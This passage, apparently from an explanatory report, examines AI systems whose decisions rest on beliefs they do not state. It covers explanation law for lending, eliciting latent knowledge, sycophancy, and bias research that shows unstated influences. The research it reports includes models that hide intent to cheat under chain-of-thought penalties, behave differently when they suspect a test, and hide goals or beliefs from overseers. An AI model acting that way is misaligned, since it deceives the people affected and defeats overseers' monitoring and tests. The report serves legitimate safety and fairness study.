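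The GDPR right covers decisions based solely on automated processing. The Court had held earlier that a credit score can itself count as such a decision if the lender draws strongly on it. But a lender whose officers seriously consider each case may fall outside the rule. The AI Act has a separate, broader right that applies when an organisation bases its decision on the output of a high-risk system, even if a person makes the final choice. According to the AI Act Service Desk's *Article 86*, a person significantly affected by such a decision can demand "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role and of "the main elements of the decision taken". This right applies only where other EU law does not already provide it.

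A false reason should fail this test too, because it is not a main element of the decision. But a lender might reply that if its officer read the system's recommendation, checked the credit history and refused the loan because the history was short, then the short history was a main element of the *officer's* decision. The explanation would be sincere, but it would still omit the belief behind the system's recommendation.

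It is unclear whether anyone can use Article 86 yet. The Austrian Sozialministerium's manual *Enlightenment 4.0* (2025) gave the article's starting date as 2 August 2026, before the Omnibus changed the timetable. The Omnibus does not list Article 86 among the provisions it delays, and it left the general starting date unchanged. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules that classify systems as high-risk do not apply until December 2027 at the earliest.

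In the United States, Regulation B, which implements the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, requires lenders that refuse credit to state the specific principal reasons. Under its official commentary, those reasons must accurately describe the factors the lender actually considered. A plausible but false reason therefore breaks the rule, and a lender that passes on whatever reason its AI system gives may be breaking it unknowingly. But the commentary does not require a lender to explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant. A notice that listed "employment" might comply without revealing that the system expected the applicant's whole industry to collapse.

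The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) applied this duty to complex algorithms in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). It said that lenders may not use an algorithm too complex for them to give specific and accurate reasons. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders should not tick the nearest reason on its sample form when the real one is missing. The CFPB withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025 (*Withdrawn Guidance*). Regulation B still applies. The National Consumer Law Center (NCLC, 2025) explains how lawyers can still use the withdrawn interpretations in court, but lenders no longer have a current CFPB statement that complexity does not excuse them from this duty.

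### Testing before release

Developers who test a system assume that it will behave in use as it did in the tests. That assumption can fail without any awareness on the system's part. The lending system could pass every test on last year's applications and form its belief about the collapsing industry only when it reads this year's news. The tests would then include no case where the belief could do damage.

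Evaluation awareness, a model's belief that it is being tested, causes a different problem. Current models sometimes recognise tests, and this can affect the results even if the model is not trying to deceive anyone. If training rewarded careful answers to prompts that look like exam questions, such prompts may produce more careful answers. A model may also go along with a dangerous request because the scenario looks staged and it treats the request as fiction. Testers would then overestimate the danger.

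A little algebra shows when test results carry over. Let $e_1$ be the system's error rate when it believes it is being tested and $e_0$ its error rate when it does not. Let $q$ be the share of test cases in which it has this belief and $p$ the share of real cases. If the test cases otherwise resemble the real ones, the error rate is $q e_1 + (1-q)e_0$ in the tests and $p e_1 + (1-p)e_0$ in use. Subtracting the first from the second gives

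$$\text{error in use} - \text{error in tests} = (q - p)(e_0 - e_1).$$

The gap disappears if $e_0 = e_1$, meaning the belief does not affect behaviour, or if $q = p$, meaning the belief is equally common in tests and in use. The second condition holds for a system that never has the belief and for one that always suspects a test.

Suppose a system approves dangerous requests 5% of the time when it thinks they are real and 0.1% of the time when it thinks they are tests. If it recognises 90% of tests and mistakes 5% of real requests for tests, it will approve about 0.6% of dangerous requests in tests and 4.8% in use. Running ten times as many tests would make the 0.6% estimate more precise but would not reveal the 4.8%.

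If the model mentions in its chain of thought that the situation looks like a test, testers can set those runs aside and look at the rest. If it suspects a test but doesn't mention it, testers can't identify those runs, and they can't tell whether good behaviour comes from a safe system or from one that is careful only when it suspects a test.

The best remedy that needs no access to the system's beliefs is to make $q$ and $p$ equal. A lender can run a new system on live applications for a few months while the old system still makes the decisions. The new system receives the same inputs as in real use, so it cannot tell the trial from real use. Random checks after release serve the same purpose. Neither method works for cases as rare as a missile attack, because testers have to invent them, and an invented case may contain signs that it is a test.

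### Investigation after harm

When a decision has caused harm, investigators ask whoever made it to explain it. A human official can draw on her memory of the decision, though it may be unreliable. A language model asked the same question a week later usually has only the text in its prompt. The activations that produced the decision are gone unless someone stored them. The model generates an explanation that fits the file and the reason originally given, which a loan officer who had no part in the decision could also do.

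Asking the model to explain its decision is slightly better in the same conversation than in a new one, because attention can still draw on the activations for the earlier text. But the model may just produce the kind of explanation that raters tend to approve of.

So it is weak evidence when the system repeats its original reason. Say an investigator thinks it equally likely that the short credit history did or did not cause the refusal. If it did, the system might repeat that reason 95% of the time. If it did not, the system might still repeat it 90% of the time, because the reason is there in the file. On these invented figures, hearing it again should raise her confidence from 50% to

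$$\frac{0.95}{0.95 + 0.90} \approx 51\%.$$

Good records are more useful than an interview. In CK's case, the expert appointed by the Vienna court concluded that Dun & Bradstreet should disclose CK's data, the formula, the value it gave her on each factor and the ranges within which different data received the same value. The expert also said that, to let her check all this, the agency should list the scores the same rule had produced in the six months before and after hers. Anyone could then apply the formula and check whether it gave those scores, without trusting the agency's account. The Court of Justice did not require this much for an explanation to an individual, but this level of disclosure is a good model for an investigation.

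A lender that uses a language model has no short formula to disclose. An investigator can still rerun a loan decision with a different employer listed for the applicant to see whether the refusal disappears, but only if the lender has kept the exact model version, the sampling settings and the complete input, including any documents the system looked up. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) notes that the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems include record-keeping, and that the Omnibus delayed these requirements together with Article 14.

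If the refusal disappears, the investigator knows that the employer mattered but not why. The system may believe that the industry is failing or that this firm is about to cut wages, or it may use the employer as a clue to the applicant's ethnicity. Each explanation needs a different remedy, and the last may involve unlawful discrimination. The investigator can use the system's own account to decide which explanations to test, as long as they don't treat it as proof.

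A reliable belief detector would give each of these checks information that it now lacks:

| Check | What it assumes | How a hidden belief defeats it | What a belief detector would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| A person reviews each recommendation | The reviewer can see what led to the recommendation | The stated reason is true of the case, so she confirms it, although an unstated belief caused the recommendation | The belief that influenced the recommendation, so that she can check whether it is true |
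| The person affected receives a reason | The reason caused the decision | The person corrects or contests the wrong thing | Whether the system relied on the stated reason, and what else it relied on |
| Developers test the system before release | The system behaves in use as it does in tests | The system behaves differently because it believes it is being tested | The test runs in which the system had that belief |
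| Investigators examine a decision after harm | The system's later account describes how it reached the decision | The system generates a plausible account from the file | What the system represented when it made the decision, from stored or recomputed activations |

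## Why might training produce a system that believes one thing and says another?

All of these checks would work better if developers could train a system to report what it believes. Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021), in *Eliciting latent knowledge*, looked for a training method that would guarantee this and found that nearly every method they considered could fail.

### The diamond and the camera

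In their thought experiment, an AI system controls a building full of sensors and machinery that protects a diamond. One part of the system, the predictor, uses the camera footage so far to predict what the camera will show if the system carries out a possible plan. People rate examples of predicted footage, and the system chooses plans whose footage they would rate highly. People have to judge by the footage because many plans are too complicated for them to follow.

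Suppose that under one plan, a thief takes the diamond and leaves the camera showing a picture of it. People approve the plan because the predicted footage looks perfect. But a working camera would show an empty pedestal, so the predictor must have represented the tampering somewhere to compute that footage. This representation affects what the system does, but nobody learns of the theft.

More cameras would help until the system found a plan that fooled all of them. Christiano and colleagues would instead add a reporter, a second output that draws on the predictor's internal computations and answers questions such as "Is the diamond still on the pedestal?" People would train the reporter on simple scenarios in which they know what happened, including clumsy attempts at tampering, and hope that it also answers correctly when they don't know.

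Two different reporters would do equally well in this training. A "direct translator" finds what the predictor represents about the diamond and puts it into words. A "human simulator" works out what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that answer. Both give the same answer whenever people can tell what happened, which includes every training scenario. When a thief fakes what the camera shows, the direct translator reports that the diamond is gone, while the human simulator reports that it is safe. If people mislabel a few training scenarios, the human simulator scores higher because it reproduces their mistakes.

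A partial remedy is to have someone stage thefts that other people cannot spot, and to train the reporter on that person's account of what happened. This would penalize a reporter that simulates an ordinary viewer, but not one that simulates an ideal viewer who checks the footage for every trick a person could think of. The second reporter would still miss tricks that rely on facts no person knows.

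Developers could also penalise complicated reporters, since simulating a person's whole understanding seems harder than looking up one fact. This penalty fails if the predictor represents the world so differently from people, say as individual atoms, that finding the diamond in it requires a more complicated reporter than simulating a person does. Christiano and colleagues had more hope for penalising reporters that compute for a long time, because the direct translator can reuse work the predictor has already done.

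Christiano and colleagues reject a method if they can describe any coherent case in which it fails, however unlikely, because they want methods that will still work on systems far more capable than people. They show that training could produce a human simulator, but they don't estimate how often it would.

### Honesty in a causal diagram

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) express the problem mathematically in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, using causal influence diagrams, in which arrows run from causes to effects. A diagram has chance variables for facts about the world, decision variables for what an AI system chooses, and a utility variable for the score that training rewards. An arrow from a variable into a decision means that the system observes that variable before it decides.

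One example is a system that reads weather reports and answers questions about the weather. Temperature, rainfall and wind speed are observable, so each directly affects the system's answer. Sunshine affects these measurements but isn't in the reports, so it is latent, meaning the system can only infer it. Whether a variable is latent depends on the observer. Neptune was latent for the astronomers who inferred its position from the orbit of Uranus, until Johann Galle saw it through a telescope in 1846. In training, the important variables are those latent for the developers, because developers cannot score an answer against a fact they cannot observe.

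Friedl and colleagues use one diagram, $\mathcal{M}^*$, for the world as it is and another, $\mathcal{M}^A$, for the world as the system represents it. An answer is truthful if it is correct in $\mathcal{M}^*$. The answer $y$ to a question about a variable $Y$ is honest if no other value is more probable under $\mathcal{M}^A$:

$$P_A(y \mid o) = \max_{y'} P_A(y' \mid o).$$

Here $o$ is everything the system observes when it answers, $P_A(y \mid o)$ is the probability that $\mathcal{M}^A$ assigns to the value $y$ given $o$, and the maximum is over all possible values $y'$. An honest answer can still be false, as when a football referee trusts linesmen who are right 99% of the time and repeats one of their mistakes.

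This definition covers only a system's best guess, which is a serious limitation in high-stakes decisions. In the invented lending example, the belief about a failing industry raises an applicant's predicted risk of default to only 22%, so the honest answer to "Will he default?" is still "no". A system could be honest in this sense and never reveal the belief that led to his rejection. Friedl and colleagues acknowledge that questions about probabilities would need a different definition of honesty.

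### What the theorems prove

Theorem 4.1 shows that a system's honest answers are the same as the true answers if it observes enough to determine the right answer and is sufficiently capable. The proof builds on an earlier result that a system must have learned an almost accurate causal model of its environment if it chooses almost optimally however that environment changes. Once the model is accurate enough, the system's best guess is always right. So developers who can recognise true answers can encourage honesty by rewarding them.

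Training can produce a system that says something it doesn't believe when the evaluator who scores its answers can be wrong. Theorem 5.1 covers an evaluator who makes "learnable" mistakes during training, meaning the system observes enough to predict when the evaluator's answer will differ from the most likely true answer. To get the highest score, the system then has to give the evaluator's wrong answer.

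Any system that fully masters such a training task will therefore be an evaluation simulator, meaning it gives the answer its evaluator would mark as correct rather than the answer it believes. This is a more general version of the human simulator, since the evaluator might be a program. Random errors in the evaluation don't necessarily have this effect, because no system can learn to predict them.

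Suppose the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances. An honest system and an evaluation simulator then get the same perfect score in training. A training method that does not favor one equally capable system over another may produce the simulator, so it cannot guarantee honesty (Theorem 5.2).

### An invented example: 1,000 payslips

Suppose a lender trains a system to answer the question "Is this payslip genuine?" The training set contains 1,000 payslips. Inspectors can see every relevant fact about each one, and they judge them all correctly. An honest system and an evaluation simulator would both score 1,000.

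The lender then uses the system on 1,000 new payslips. For 950 of them, an inspector could again see the decisive facts, so the honest system and the simulator give the same answers. The other 50 are forgeries too good for an inspector to notice when looking at one file at a time. The system detects them because the same unusual layout appears in applications from supposedly unrelated firms. The honest system answers "forged" and the simulator answers "genuine".

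| | Honest system | Evaluation simulator |
|---|---|---|
| Training: answers the inspectors mark as correct | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Use: answers that are true | 1,000 | 950 |
| Use: answers the inspectors would mark as correct | 950 | 1,000 |

Inspectors who graded answers from deployment would conclude that the simulator was the better system. If the lender kept training with those grades, the inspectors' mistakes would be learnable and Theorem 5.1 would apply, so training would favour the simulator.

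A larger training set of the same kind would not help, because both systems are certain to get a perfect score on it, so the score doesn't show which one the lender has. The lender needs cases where their answers would differ. It could forge 20 payslips well enough to fool the inspectors and swap them for 20 of the 1,000. A system that simulated the inspectors would then score 980. But a system that simulated the lender's own forgers, and recognised only the tricks those forgers knew, would still score 1,000.

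Some recent training methods try to exploit such differences in information. For instance, *Split Personality Training* (2026) aims to give a model a second, honest persona.

If someone who saw only the model's output could have written the training data, the easiest thing for the model to learn is to imitate that person. So one method uses an outside model that has information on which responses came from a prompt that introduced a bias. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes training a model on feedback of varying quality, with the quality labeled, in the hope that the deployed model will answer as it would for an ideal evaluator.

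### How far the impossibility result reaches

Theorem 5.2 establishes only that training may produce the simulator, and it gives no probability. An evaluation simulator gets a perfect score, so a method that might produce any system with a perfect score might produce the simulator. The proof therefore depends mostly on the assumption of indifference, which means that for all the developers know, the method could produce either system. Actual training may well favour one of them. Christiano and colleagues found it plausible that translating the predictor's own understanding is the most natural way for a reporter to answer.

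The theorem also leaves open whether a method that does distinguish between equally capable systems could guarantee honesty. An honest system and a simulator behave identically in training but compute their answers differently, so a method that used their activations might tell them apart. Friedl and colleagues suggest research on feedback of this kind.

Friedl and colleagues also assume that the developers and the system describe the world with the same set of variables. *ARC's first technical report*, the Alignment Research Center's announcement of the 2021 work, identifies mapping between an AI system's model of the world and a person's as the core difficulty. Friedl and colleagues set that difficulty aside, so they prove that the simulator is possible even for a system that shares all our concepts, but do not show what honesty would mean for a system that doesn't.

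Theorems 4.1 and 5.1 also assume that the system's answer doesn't affect anything else its score depends on. Lending can violate this assumption, because refusing someone a loan may cause them to miss payments on other debts.

### Rewarding agreeable answers

The evaluation simulator comes from thought experiments and proofs, but researchers have repeatedly observed a closely related behavior, sycophancy, in which a model endorses what the user seems to believe even when that belief is false.

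*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) explains how human feedback can make a language model more sycophantic. Developers first use raters' comparisons to train a reward model, which predicts which of two answers people will prefer. They then train the language model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. If raters tend to prefer answers that agree with the user, the reward model learns to favour agreement, and training the language model on its scores amplifies that preference.

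In the simplest case, every agreeing answer has the same reward, which exceeds the reward of every correcting answer by $\Delta$. If the model agrees with a false belief with probability $p$ before this training and $p'$ after it, then

$$\frac{p'}{1-p'} = \frac{p}{1-p}\, e^{\beta\Delta},$$

where $\beta$ measures how strongly training pursues reward. Suppose raters prefer the agreeing answer in 60% of comparisons. In the standard reward model, $\Delta$ is then $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or about 0.41. With $\beta = 5$, a model that agreed 20% of the time will agree about 65% of the time. A mild preference among raters has become the model's usual behaviour. But a model that agreed only 0.1% of the time will still agree less than 1% of the time, so training of this strength does little where the model was already firm.

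Shapira and colleagues tested public reward models on factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged the assistant's answer. For each question, they compared 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. Agreement earned the higher average reward on roughly 30% to 40% of questions. Generating more responses and picking the one with the highest reward made agreement more common on those questions and less common on the rest.

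It is less clear why raters favour agreement. They may find it more supportive or share the user's mistake. *Epistemic Traps* (2026) adds that sycophancy can be a rational response to biased feedback when a system's model of its raters is too simple.

None of this shows that a sycophantic model believes something other than what it writes. *Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this more directly with a simulated shop. An AI assistant helped a user who wanted a certain feature, such as 5G, but could see only the prices of three products. When the assistant's information showed that the cheapest product lacked the feature or had a poor version of it, a small Llama model described the feature positively in 11.8% of cases. After training that rewarded immediate user satisfaction, it did so in 67.9%. When the assistant had no information about the feature, the same training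 raised the figure from 20.9% to 84.5%.

To estimate what the model believed, Liang and colleagues asked it multiple-choice questions and recorded the probability $p$ it gave to a statement being true. They compared this with $y$, which is 1 if the model claimed that the statement was true and 0 if it claimed the opposite. Their "Bullshit Index", named after the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's account of speech that disregards truth, is

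$$\text{BI} = 1 - |r(p, y)|,$$

where $r$ is the correlation between belief and claim. An index near 1 means that claims hardly depend on beliefs. A consistent liar would score near 0, just as an honest speaker would, because a lie depends on the belief it contradicts. The index rose by about 0.29 after training. Liang and colleagues conclude that the model had not so much become confused about the truth as stopped committing itself to reporting it.

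This is good evidence that rewarding satisfaction can make a model's claims differ from what it represents internally, at least in small models. It is weaker evidence of hidden belief, because the multiple-choice questions revealed the belief, and a user who asked differently might have learned it too. Also, a belief that no longer affects the model's claims only counts as hidden if it affects something else, such as which product the model recommends.

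The same training also made "paltering", the use of true statements to mislead, more common and more harmful. Paltering lowered the measured value of users' purchases by an estimated 0.49 points before training and 0.89 points afterwards. The lender's "short credit history" misleads applicants in much the same way.

### Training a model not to voice certain views

Developers can train a model to avoid a subject or repeat an approved line by rewarding the approved text and penalising the rest. This training succeeds once the model stops writing the unwanted text, even if the model still internally represents what that text would have said.

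Casademunt and colleagues observed this kind of suppression in the censored Qwen3 models, which occasionally give the facts they usually deny. It could also happen when a developer means well. If a lender penalises a model for mentioning ethnicity in its reasons, the model will stop mentioning it but may still infer an applicant's ethnicity and use it. This lending example is conjecture, though the training would work in the same way.

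### Rewarding reasoning text for how it looks

If a grader rewards a chain of thought for looking careful or harmless, a model can earn the reward by reasoning better or by writing reasons that only look better. The grader sees only the text, so it cannot distinguish the two.

In 2025, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported penalising a model during training when its chain of thought showed that it intended to cheat on coding tasks. Moderate training of this kind helped, but with too much, the model kept cheating and stopped revealing its intention. An overseer reading the chain of thought would then be worse off than without the penalty.

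Even without such a reward, having a model write out its reasoning does not ensure that it is candid. When Liang and colleagues told several models to reason before answering, their answers contained more paltering (misleading with true statements) and more empty rhetoric.

### False facts in the training data

A model learns about the world from its training text, so anyone who can add enough text can try to teach it something false. They might write hundreds of news reports, analyses and forum posts as if everyone knew that a certain industry was about to collapse. Training on these documents makes the model more likely to produce text that fits the claim, and it may come to represent the claim as true. If the model later refuses a loan because of the claim, nothing in this training will have taught it to mention the claim when it explains the refusal.

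Rowan Wang and colleagues reported in 2025 that, in experiments, training on synthetic documents can make models behave as if false facts were true, though it worked least well for very implausible ones. Someone might be able to use the technique to bias a working lending system without anyone noticing, but this is conjecture. An implanted belief is easier to find than a suppressed one because the model may state it freely when asked about the relevant industry, so it stays hidden mainly when nobody thinks to ask.

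### Strategic concealment

A system might also hide a belief because revealing it would interfere with a goal. This would require a goal that its overseers do not share, a belief that they would stop the system if they knew, and enough planning ability to choose its answers accordingly. The imagined energy-grid system that hides its priorities from the city has all three.

An evaluation simulator gives the answer an evaluator would approve whether or not anyone is checking, because that is what it learned to do. A strategic system seeks approval only as a means to another goal, so it may stop giving approved answers once it expects no consequences.

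Some evidence supports parts of this account. When Liang and colleagues told models to serve both a user and an institution with conflicting interests, every kind of misleading language they measured became more common. But the conflict came from the prompt, not from a goal the models had acquired in training. Frontier models have concealed their actions in some tests, but it is still conjecture that ordinary training gives a model a lasting goal and a policy of hiding it. Good training scores could not settle the question, because a system that hid its goal well would score as highly as an honest one.

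## Have models been found to act on beliefs they do not state?

Researchers usually look for unstated influences by changing one detail of a case. If the decision changes, they check whether the model's reasoning mentions that detail. They have found unstated influences in many models, including influences on decisions about jobs and loans. Far fewer studies show that the influence was a belief, because that also requires evidence of what the model represents as true.

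### Race and gender in hiring

In *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability*, Karvonen and Marks (2025) had models decide which applicants to interview. They took 111 real résumés for information technology jobs and changed the names to signal a Black or white, male or female applicant. Every prompt told the model not to discriminate. When the prompt contained little besides the résumé, the four open models they tested invited each group about equally often, with gaps of at most 2 percentage points.

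Karvonen and Marks then added details a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its location and a description of its culture from its careers page. With Meta's details in the prompt, the gap for one open model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 to 11 points in favour of Black applicants. Three commercial models (GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash) showed gaps of 6 to 9 points when they answered only yes or no. Having the models reason first removed the gap, and telling them to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought it back. Wherever gaps appeared, they favoured Black over white applicants and women over men. The gaps persisted after Karvonen and Marks deleted Meta's language about diversity, so they weren't simply a response to it.

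The researchers searched the commercial models' reasoning for words about race and gender, and also had GPT-4o review it. Neither method found any mention. They looked most closely at Claude 4 Sonnet, in a setting where it invited Black and female applicants 10 to 11 percentage points more often. Its decision changed with the applicant's apparent race or gender on 63 résumés, and its reasoning never acknowledged this. With only 63 cases, the true rate of acknowledgment could still be as high as about 5%, so the model's reasoning might occasionally mention the influence, but a reviewer could not rely on it to do so.

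Models can also infer race from other details. Karvonen and Marks removed the names and added membership of an alumni network from either a historically Black college, such as Howard, or a mostly white university, such as Georgetown. The open models favoured applicants from the historically Black colleges. A college may signal other things, such as prestige, so this result alone does not prove that the models were responding to race.

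Better evidence comes from changing the activations. From a separate set of synthetic texts, Karvonen and Marks computed a direction $u$ in which activations for Black and white people differed on average. They then moved every activation $v$ to the midpoint between the two groups:

$$v' = v - \big(\langle v, u\rangle - b\big)\,u.$$

Here $\langle v, u\rangle$ measures how far $v$ lies along the direction, and $b$ is the midpoint. If the averages for the two groups were 3 and 1, every activation would get the value 2, and the model could no longer use this direction to tell the groups apart. They did the same for gender. The gaps typically fell below 1 point and always below 2.5, including the gap that the colleges had caused. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by only 0.1 to 3.7 points, so the edit had not simply broken the models.

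These models therefore represented something close to race and used it in their decisions, which meets Herrmann and Levinstein's use requirement. But Karvonen and Marks edited the activations of open models and searched the reasoning of commercial ones, so no single model provided both kinds of evidence.

### Influences that nobody thought to test

Karvonen and Marks had to suspect race and gender before they could test for them. Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026), in *Biases in the Blind Spot*, automated this step. In their method, a language model reads 30 applications and proposes details that might affect the decision. For each detail, it writes two versions of many applications, one with the detail and one without. Let $D^+$ be the number of applications that the model under test accepts only with the detail, and $D^-$ the number it accepts only without it. If the detail has no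 effect, chance should change decisions in both directions about equally often, and

$$z = \frac{D^+ - D^-}{\sqrt{D^+ + D^-}}$$

should rarely be above 2 or below −2. Arcuschin and colleagues set a stricter threshold because they tested many details at once. They counted a detail as an "unverbalized bias" if it passed this threshold and the model cited it in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed. Even dismissing the detail as irrelevant counted as citing it.

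Researchers tested seven models on hiring, loan and university admissions decisions. In one loan case, they changed only a sentence about the applicant's religion. Claude Sonnet 4 treated the same debt-to-income ratio as an insurmountable problem in one version and as acceptable in the other. Across 2,500 applications, its approval rate was 3.7 percentage points higher for applicants from minority religions, and it cited religion in only 12.4% of the decisions that changed between versions.

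That gap amounts to about 92 applications. The reported significance corresponds to a $z$ of about 4.9, which implies that roughly 350 decisions changed, about 220 in favour of the minority religion and 130 against it. Because decisions changed in both directions, rerunning an application once with a different religion could not show that religion had caused a refusal.

The effects in hiring were 3 to 5 points. Every significant unstated race or gender effect favoured women or minorities. The method also found influences that nobody had tested on these tasks. For example, two Gemma models approved more loans when the application had a formal tone or showed good English. To check the method, Arcuschin and colleagues instructed a model to favour certain details, either secretly or openly. The method caught 34 of the 40 secret preferences and correctly left out all 40 open ones.

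Some models mention such influences much more often than others. Grok 4.1 Fast mentioned one race-related detail in 67.5% of its responses, while GPT-4.1 mentioned it in 6%. Grok's responses sometimes cited an applicant's background as an advantage and sometimes described it as irrelevant.

In the invented lending example, this method would probably show that an applicant's industry affects the model's decision, but not why. Arcuschin and colleagues also point out that some of the influences they detect may be legitimate reasons the model didn't mention.

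### What models say about a group and how they judge its dialect

Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) compared models' stated views with their judgements in *AI generates covertly racist decisions about people based on their dialect*. They gave 12 models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4, short texts in African American English and in standard American English, and asked them to describe the writer. One text said "I be so happy when I wake up from a bad dream", and its counterpart used "I am" instead of "I be". The prompts did not mention race.

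When Hofmann and colleagues asked GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 directly about African Americans, the adjectives most strongly associated with the group were all positive. But the models most strongly associated writers of African American English with negative adjectives only. The 12 models in the study also matched these writers with less prestigious jobs, and in a hypothetical murder trial they chose the death penalty more often for defendants who used the dialect. Training on human feedback had improved the models' stated views of African Americans without changing their judgements of people who used the dialect, so the gap between the two grew.

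The experiment revealed a harmful inconsistency, but it did not show that the models represented any negative claim about African Americans as true, or that they were hiding such a belief. Describing a group and describing the writer of a sentence are different tasks, and a model may have learned different associations for each from its training text.

Newer models have the same problem. In *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation*, Törnberg (2026) tested 19 models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, on 15 short self-introductions written in both dialects. All 19 were less likely to rate the writer as hireable when the text was in African American English, by 30.5 percentage points on average, and the difference was statistically significant for 14 of them. But when Törnberg changed only the name in a set of short biographies, all 19 rated people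 with Black names as more hireable, by 3.1 points on average.

Törnberg suggests that developers corrected the bias that auditors most often test for and missed one that is harder to notice. An auditor who changed only names would conclude that these models favour Black applicants. However, 15 texts is a small sample. Törnberg also wrote them to contain many features of the dialect, so the gap for a typical job application may be much smaller.

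In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) had three models rate 2,019 pairs of texts for traits such as intelligence and politeness. Each pair contained a real tweet and its translation into standard English. The gap between the dialects' ratings widened when the models rated both texts together, as a recruiter's tool might do when it ranks candidates. For DeepSeek-V3, the average effect was 52% larger than when it rated each text alone.

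In these direct comparisons, naming the dialects widened the gap further for two of the three models. Kondapally and colleagues see this as contradicting the earlier finding that bias is weaker when race is explicit. The two results may be compatible, since Hofmann and colleagues asked about African Americans as a group, while Kondapally and colleagues labelled the dialect of a particular tweet. But an overseer can't assume that a model will correct for a bias once the prompt draws attention to it.

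### Do models admit using a hint?

Hidden influences are easier to study when researchers plant them. In 2025, Chen and colleagues at Anthropic gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured one of the answers. When a model switched to the hinted answer, the hint had probably caused the switch, so the researchers checked whether the model's reasoning mentioned it. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek-R1 in 39%.

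*Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025) reports a higher figure for R1 on a similar test. R1 described the influence of a cue 59% of the time, compared with 7% for a DeepSeek model without reasoning training. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites work by Cornish and Rogers, who gave R1 445 logic puzzles and found that it acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. This may be because a harmful hint conflicts with what the model works out for itself, so the model has to address the conflict in writing, whereas a helpful hint causes no conflict. Because the rate varies so much between tests and types of hint, no single percentage describes how openly a model reasons.

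Better results on planted hints may not carry over to influences that nobody planted. Arcuschin and colleagues compared QwQ-32B, a reasoning model, with a related model that had no reasoning training, and found the same number of unstated biases in their loan decisions. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025), which also used no planted hints, found that models sometimes argue for the same answer to two contradictory questions. For instance, a model might answer yes when asked whether A is larger than B, and yes again when asked whether B is larger than A. It might give plausible reasons each time, but at least one of those arguments cannot be what determined its answer.

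Researchers call a chain of thought *faithful* if it describes the process that produced the answer. It is *monitorable* if someone reading it can tell whether the model is doing a particular thing, such as cheating on a test. Monitorability may be enough for an overseer, because reasoning that omits many influences on the answer may still reveal a plan to cheat.

Models' reasoning may be getting harder to monitor. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview: GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the reasoning of its current flagship model is less monitorable. Experiments on models from 2025 may therefore overstate what an overseer could learn by reading Astra's reasoning. Even in 2025, parts of some models' reasoning were hard to follow. The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem* describes a study by OpenAI and the testing organisation Apollo Research in which words such as "marinade" and "watchers" appeared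 far more often than normal, with several apparent meanings.

### Why the reasoning is still worth reading

Emmons and colleagues (2025), cited by Arcuschin and colleagues, argue that a model needs its chain of thought when a task is complex enough. A model computes each token with a fixed number of layers, which limits how many steps it can take in a row without writing anything down. A system that spends hours trying to break into a computer network has to keep track of what it has tried, mainly in its own text, so it would be hard for it to carry out such a plan without writing some of it down.

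When screening a résumé, by contrast, a model can reach a decision without written steps and then give any reasons that sound right. Karvonen and Marks suggest that this may be why the reasoning in their experiment never mentioned race or gender.

Chen and colleagues found that models were less likely to mention hints on harder questions, which seems to count against this argument. But their experiment doesn't test what happens when a model needs to write its reasoning down, because a model given a hint can answer even a hard question by copying the suggested answer.

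The more serious limitation, as Arcuschin and colleagues point out, is that a chain of thought may be incomplete even when the model needs it to reach an answer. The lending system might need to write out a long calculation of income and debts, while an unstated belief about the applicant's industry raises one of the estimates. Reading the chain of thought therefore protects better against long, complicated plans than against a single unstated judgement. Many decisions about loans, jobs and medical tests depend on such judgements.

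### Claude's unspoken awareness of tests

Some researchers have looked for unstated beliefs in a model's activations. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) measured how often Claude Opus 4.6 represented that someone was testing it. They used natural language autoencoders, which are copies of a model trained to translate its activations into text and back. They translated the activations at 50 random tokens from each response and counted the run as aware if any translation referred to a test. They also recorded whether Claude had written that it suspected a test.

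Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that Claude showed signs of suspecting a test in 16% of runs of an evaluation for destructive actions, such as deleting important files, but never mentioned the suspicion in any of them. The figure was 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a public set of programming problems, and under 1% in ordinary conversations. The rate exceeded 5% in ten of 16 evaluations, and in seven of those ten Claude never wrote that it suspected a test.

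Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could not check these figures against Claude's actual beliefs, because nobody can observe them. Instead, they changed things that should make Claude more or less likely to suspect a test and checked whether the measure rose or fell as expected.

They first compared tests with real use and, as expected, found higher awareness in many of the tests. The measure flagged two of the 50 real coding sessions, and in both the user was designing evaluations. This comparison doesn't establish whether the translations reflect Claude's belief or only the exam-like wording of the tests.

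Next they changed Claude's activations. They took the difference between its activations for a prompt saying that it was being tested and a similar prompt that did not say so. Adding this difference raised measured awareness in all six evaluations they tried, and subtracting it lowered awareness. The increase may be partly circular, because the translator could be repeating what the researchers had added. The decrease is more informative, since it suggests that Claude already had a representation of being tested that they could remove.

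They also had Claude rewrite test questions to look like ordinary requests. For example, a chemistry question with four options became a message from someone who had just made a compound in the lab and wanted help identifying it. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same in all 11 evaluations where they tried this, though several differences were small enough to be due to chance.

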